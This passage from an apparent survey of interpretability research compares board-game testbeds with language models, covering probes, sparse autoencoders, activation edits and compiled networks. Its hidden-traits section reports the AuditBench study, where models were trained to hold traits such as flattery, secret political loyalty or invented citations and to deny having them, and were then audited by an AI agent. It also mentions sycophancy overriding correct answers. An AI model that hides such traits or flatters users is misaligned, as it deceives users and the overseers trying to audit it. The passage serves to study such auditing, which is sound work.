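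The arrangement of the directions is more informative. If the model represents space, the directions for "above" and "below" should be opposites, and the directions for "above" and "left" should add up to the one for "above and left". In layer 24, "left" and "right" were 15° away from being exact opposites, "above" and "below" were 63° away, and "in front" and "behind" were 84° away. Unrelated directions would be 90° away. After the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, all three pairs were within about 12° of being opposites, and the average error for the combined relations fell from 67° to 6°.

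A small part of the activations therefore has the geometry of a simple space, but the full activations match that geometry much less well. The directions could also be opposite because "above" and "below" are opposite words. A better test would use a relation that the text implies but doesn't state. For example, if the cup is above the table and the book is below the table, then the cup is above the book, and a search for words won't find that relation.

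### Interventions without rules

If a researcher removes the knight on f3 from a chess network's internal board, the rules of chess determine which moves should become legal or illegal. If the researcher instead changes a language model's activations to mark the nurse as deceptive, no rules determine the correct reply. The model might refuse, ask for proof or answer more vaguely. Any of these responses would fit the interpretation, but the edit could also cause them by damaging something else.

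In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, Templeton and colleagues fixed a language model's feature for the bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but ordinary text would never produce a value that high. Grant and colleagues' work on unnatural activations is a reason to be careful about what such an edit shows.

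Simple facts allow more exact predictions. Tehenan and colleagues added the direction for a relation to the activations and checked whether the model's answer contained the right word. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a test called RAVEL, which replaces some of the SAE features for Paris with those for Tokyo. After a successful edit, the model's answers should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

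No fact determines what language people in Paris would speak if the city were in Japan. The test requires the country to change and the language to stay the same. This is a sensible way to check whether the two facts are stored separately, but it is a convention, like Stockfish's king-safety formula.

### Predicting what the model will do

A chess puzzle has one winning move, but a request usually has many acceptable replies. If a model detects that a user who claims to be a nurse is lying and still answers, that may be a failure, or the information may be harmless. Researchers have to decide what the model should have done before they can call the answer an error.

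On questions with known answers, language models show late reversals similar to Leela's forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues cite two cases in which the correct answer could be found in the middle layers but the final output was wrong. In one, the prompt contained false examples, and in the other, the cause was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. It is unknown whether late layers also override solutions that a model has calculated, for example in mathematics. The logit lens is also more limited on language models, because it decodes one text position at a time, whereas Leela's policy head uses all 64 squares at once. Even so, these reversals are a reason not to assume that a model whose middle layers represent "this user is being deceptive" will act on it.

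Researchers don't need to know the correct output to check a claim that is only about what the model will do, because they can run the model and see. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to test explanations this way. For example, an explanation of the reply to the nurse might imply that the model would have refused if she had not mentioned her job. A second AI system predicts the model's behaviour with and without access to an interpretability tool, and the tool's score is how much it improves the predictions. The comparison matters because a capable predictor will often guess right without the tool.

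Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in one chess network, Leela, on a selected set of puzzles, which tells us little about whether language models plan their replies. Leela is trained to match the results of a search, while predicting text may require look-ahead less often. Jenner and colleagues also needed puzzles with a single clear continuation to know which square to examine. A language model can usually continue a text in many ways, so there may be no particular later word to look for.

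### Networks built to run a known program

Since language models have no engine, researchers have built substitutes in which at least part of the answer is known. For example, the compiler Tracr translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, so the role of each part is known from the start. Compiled weights differ from those that ordinary training produces. The InterpBench collection therefore contains networks retrained to carry out the same steps with more natural weights, and with as little influence as possible from parts that have no role in the program.

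*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 of these networks, with 163 labelled components in total, to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. Each network has only about two labelled components on average, whereas Leela has 360 attention heads.

The known program is a valid reference only if the network runs it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to create new networks from 30 programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight.

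*MIB* (2025) has a similar network that identifies who receives something. For example, it should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". The network has six layers with four attention heads each. Its designers know which connections belong to the circuit, the set of parts that performs the task, so they can exactly score a method that tries to find it. If the circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 12, of which 8 are correct, the method's precision is 8/12 (67%) and its recall is 8/10 (80%).

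*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses both compiled networks and GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. For GPT-2, it compares each method's result with a circuit that earlier researchers proposed. A method that recovers this circuit agrees with their interpretation, which could be incomplete. The compiled networks avoid this problem, but they are small, and their training discourages the overlapping mechanisms that make Othello-GPT and Leela hard to interpret.

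### Models with hidden traits

Another substitute is to train a model to have a trait and see whether investigators can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattery, a secret political loyalty or a habit of inventing citations. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the trait, then trained all of them not to admit having it.

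The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model and then submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the trait. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus plain-text continuations of many varied prompts | 58.0% |
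| Chat, plus messages the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote the prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that use activations did less well. On versions that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on versions that had learned from conversations. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, also reports that current tools of this kind do not clearly help such agents.

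These scores measure the agent and the tool together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but did not help the agent, which sometimes hardly used the tools or couldn't separate the clues from noise. A low score therefore doesn't show that a tool misreads the activations. A high score can also mislead, because an agent with ten guesses could succeed by luck. One useful baseline would be the success rate of an agent that submits ten common problems without contacting the model.

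The planted trait is also a fact about the model's behaviour rather than its mechanisms, so an agent that discovers a secret loyalty through conversation has confirmed nothing about which activations represent it. *Would this change your answer?* adds that results can vary with how researchers planted the trait, and that tools that help with planted traits may not help with natural ones.

### Arithmetic and code

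Arithmetic is closer to a board game. The answer to 47 + 36 is 83, and if a researcher replaces the activations for 36 with those for 56, the model's answer should change to 103. *MIB* includes arithmetic tasks for Llama-3.1, an ordinary language model. The circuit-finding methods it compares mostly scored about the same whichever operation the model had to perform.

Researchers can know the correct answer to an addition problem without knowing how a language model reached it. The model might add the digits and carry the one, or it might combine rules such as "the answer ends in 3" and "the answer is between 80 and 90". Sandmann and colleagues cite evidence that networks can solve arithmetic with collections of such rules. Researchers face the same difficulty with Othello-GPT.

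Code is a more complete reference, because a computer can record the value of every variable after each line. After the lines "x = 3" and "x = x + 2", x is 5. A researcher can score a probe for the value of x as exactly as a probe for the knight on f3. The researcher can also compute what the rest of the program should do if x were 6. The floor still matters, because in many programs a variable's value appears directly in the text.

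### Chess positions in general language models

Researchers can also test general language models on chess itself. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling…*, fitted 737 linear probes to Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) without giving either model extra chess training. Each probe predicts the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3. The positions came from random games and were chosen so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common.

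The probes' median accuracy was 96.6% for Qwen and 88.7% for Mistral, and the least accurate probes scored 82.5% and 76.0%, respectively. General language models therefore carry a lot of information about the board, but these scores don't show how much of that information a simple summary of the moves would give.

An exact reference also reveals errors that are easy to overlook in fluent text. In one example, Qwen has to find White's best move after 18 moves by each side. It begins by listing the pieces, but it puts White's king on d1 and leaves out White's queen. Replaying the moves shows that the king is still on e1 and the queen is on d1. Probes could show whether the model had lost track of the queen or had the right board in its activations but wrote it down incorrectly.

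The same example shows why interventions on such models need careful controls. Qwen recommended a pawn move after writing that it would analyze "the position step by step". When Modenbach replaced "position" with "step" and let the model continue, it recommended a knight move instead. Modenbach collected about 4,000 points at which changing one token changed the recommended move, typically shifting Stockfish's evaluation by about 90 centipawns. If such a small change can alter the move, a different move after editing the knight on f3 is weak evidence that the edit worked as intended. Comparing the results with those of random edits of the same size would help show what the intended edit adds.

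*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained language models on chess with rewards from an expert program. The notation for moves greatly affected the results, but whether the prompt gave the current position or the list of moves hardly mattered. The models may have reconstructed the position from the moves, or they may have made little use of it in either form. The paper concludes that they had little chess knowledge of their own. A benchmark described in *Chess-World-Model* tests the reconstruction directly by having language models write out the final position of a game.

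### Do SAE rankings carry over?

If board games are a good testing ground, the SAE designs that do best there should also do well on language models. *SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and scored them on eight measures.

In board games, p-annealing clearly beat ordinary SAEs and roughly matched Gated SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was again more accurate than ordinary SAEs at reconstructing activations from fewer than 100 active features, but it ranked sixth of the seven designs, behind Gated SAEs. It did better than Gated SAEs on absorption.

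Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature responds to them instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature for words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily", which stopped responding to "Lily" in a larger dictionary that had a separate feature for that name. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, which helps preserve general features. With an average of 40 active features on Gemma-2-2B, their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a leading alternative.

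Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage on the chess network, so a researcher who relied on the chess scores would have missed this improvement. The difference may have more to do with the network's size than with chess. *SAEBench* also found no Matryoshka advantage in spurious correlation removal on Pythia-160M, a language model much smaller than Gemma, although this was one of the measures where the design had led on Gemma.

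The rankings on language models are not a reliable standard either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the *SAEBench* measures. One, spurious correlation removal, tests whether deleting a few features removes an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession. Another, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether deleting the features for one concept leaves others intact. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

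Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so that the SAEs' true quality could be calculated. When many features were deleted, better SAEs tended to score lower on spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had led on both, but the audit did not cover absorption, so it does not affect their advantage there.

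The correlation between the measures' rankings was also low, averaging 0.44 for SAEs with very different designs and 0.08 for similar SAEs. A ranking from chess that differs from one on a language model is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### A necessary first test, or too tidy?

One argument for board games is that a method should work where the answer is known before anyone trusts it where the answer is unknown. For example, the chess features that seemed to detect check mostly followed the plus sign that marks check in the notation. Researchers could find the mistake because they knew exactly when the king was in check. A language model feature that seems to detect deception could similarly follow a phrase such as "to be honest", and the mistake would be much harder to notice.

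The opposing argument is that games are too tidy for success on them to predict success elsewhere. Every square has a definite state, the rules never change, and a short list covers much of what a network needs to know. A linear probe might work well on the board because the board divides neatly into squares, but fail on deception, which has many forms and no clear boundary. The Matryoshka results suggest that a method can also perform unremarkably on chess and much better on language.

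These arguments conflict less if we judge each result by why the method passed or failed. A method could mistake a written symbol for the fact it describes in any text. A poor score caused by a small network, or by a list of squares that gives no credit for general features, is weaker evidence about language models.

Researchers could narrow the gap by testing both claims in the same general language model. In Qwen, for example, they could fit a probe for the knight on f3, compare it with a baseline based on the moves, and check whether edits change the model's answers about the board more than random edits do. They could then use the same kind of probe, layer and edit to test whether the model represents a user as deceptive. If the method failed on the knight, they would have little reason to trust it on deception in that model. Even if it worked, they would still need conversations in which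 they knew who was lying and the wording did not reveal it.
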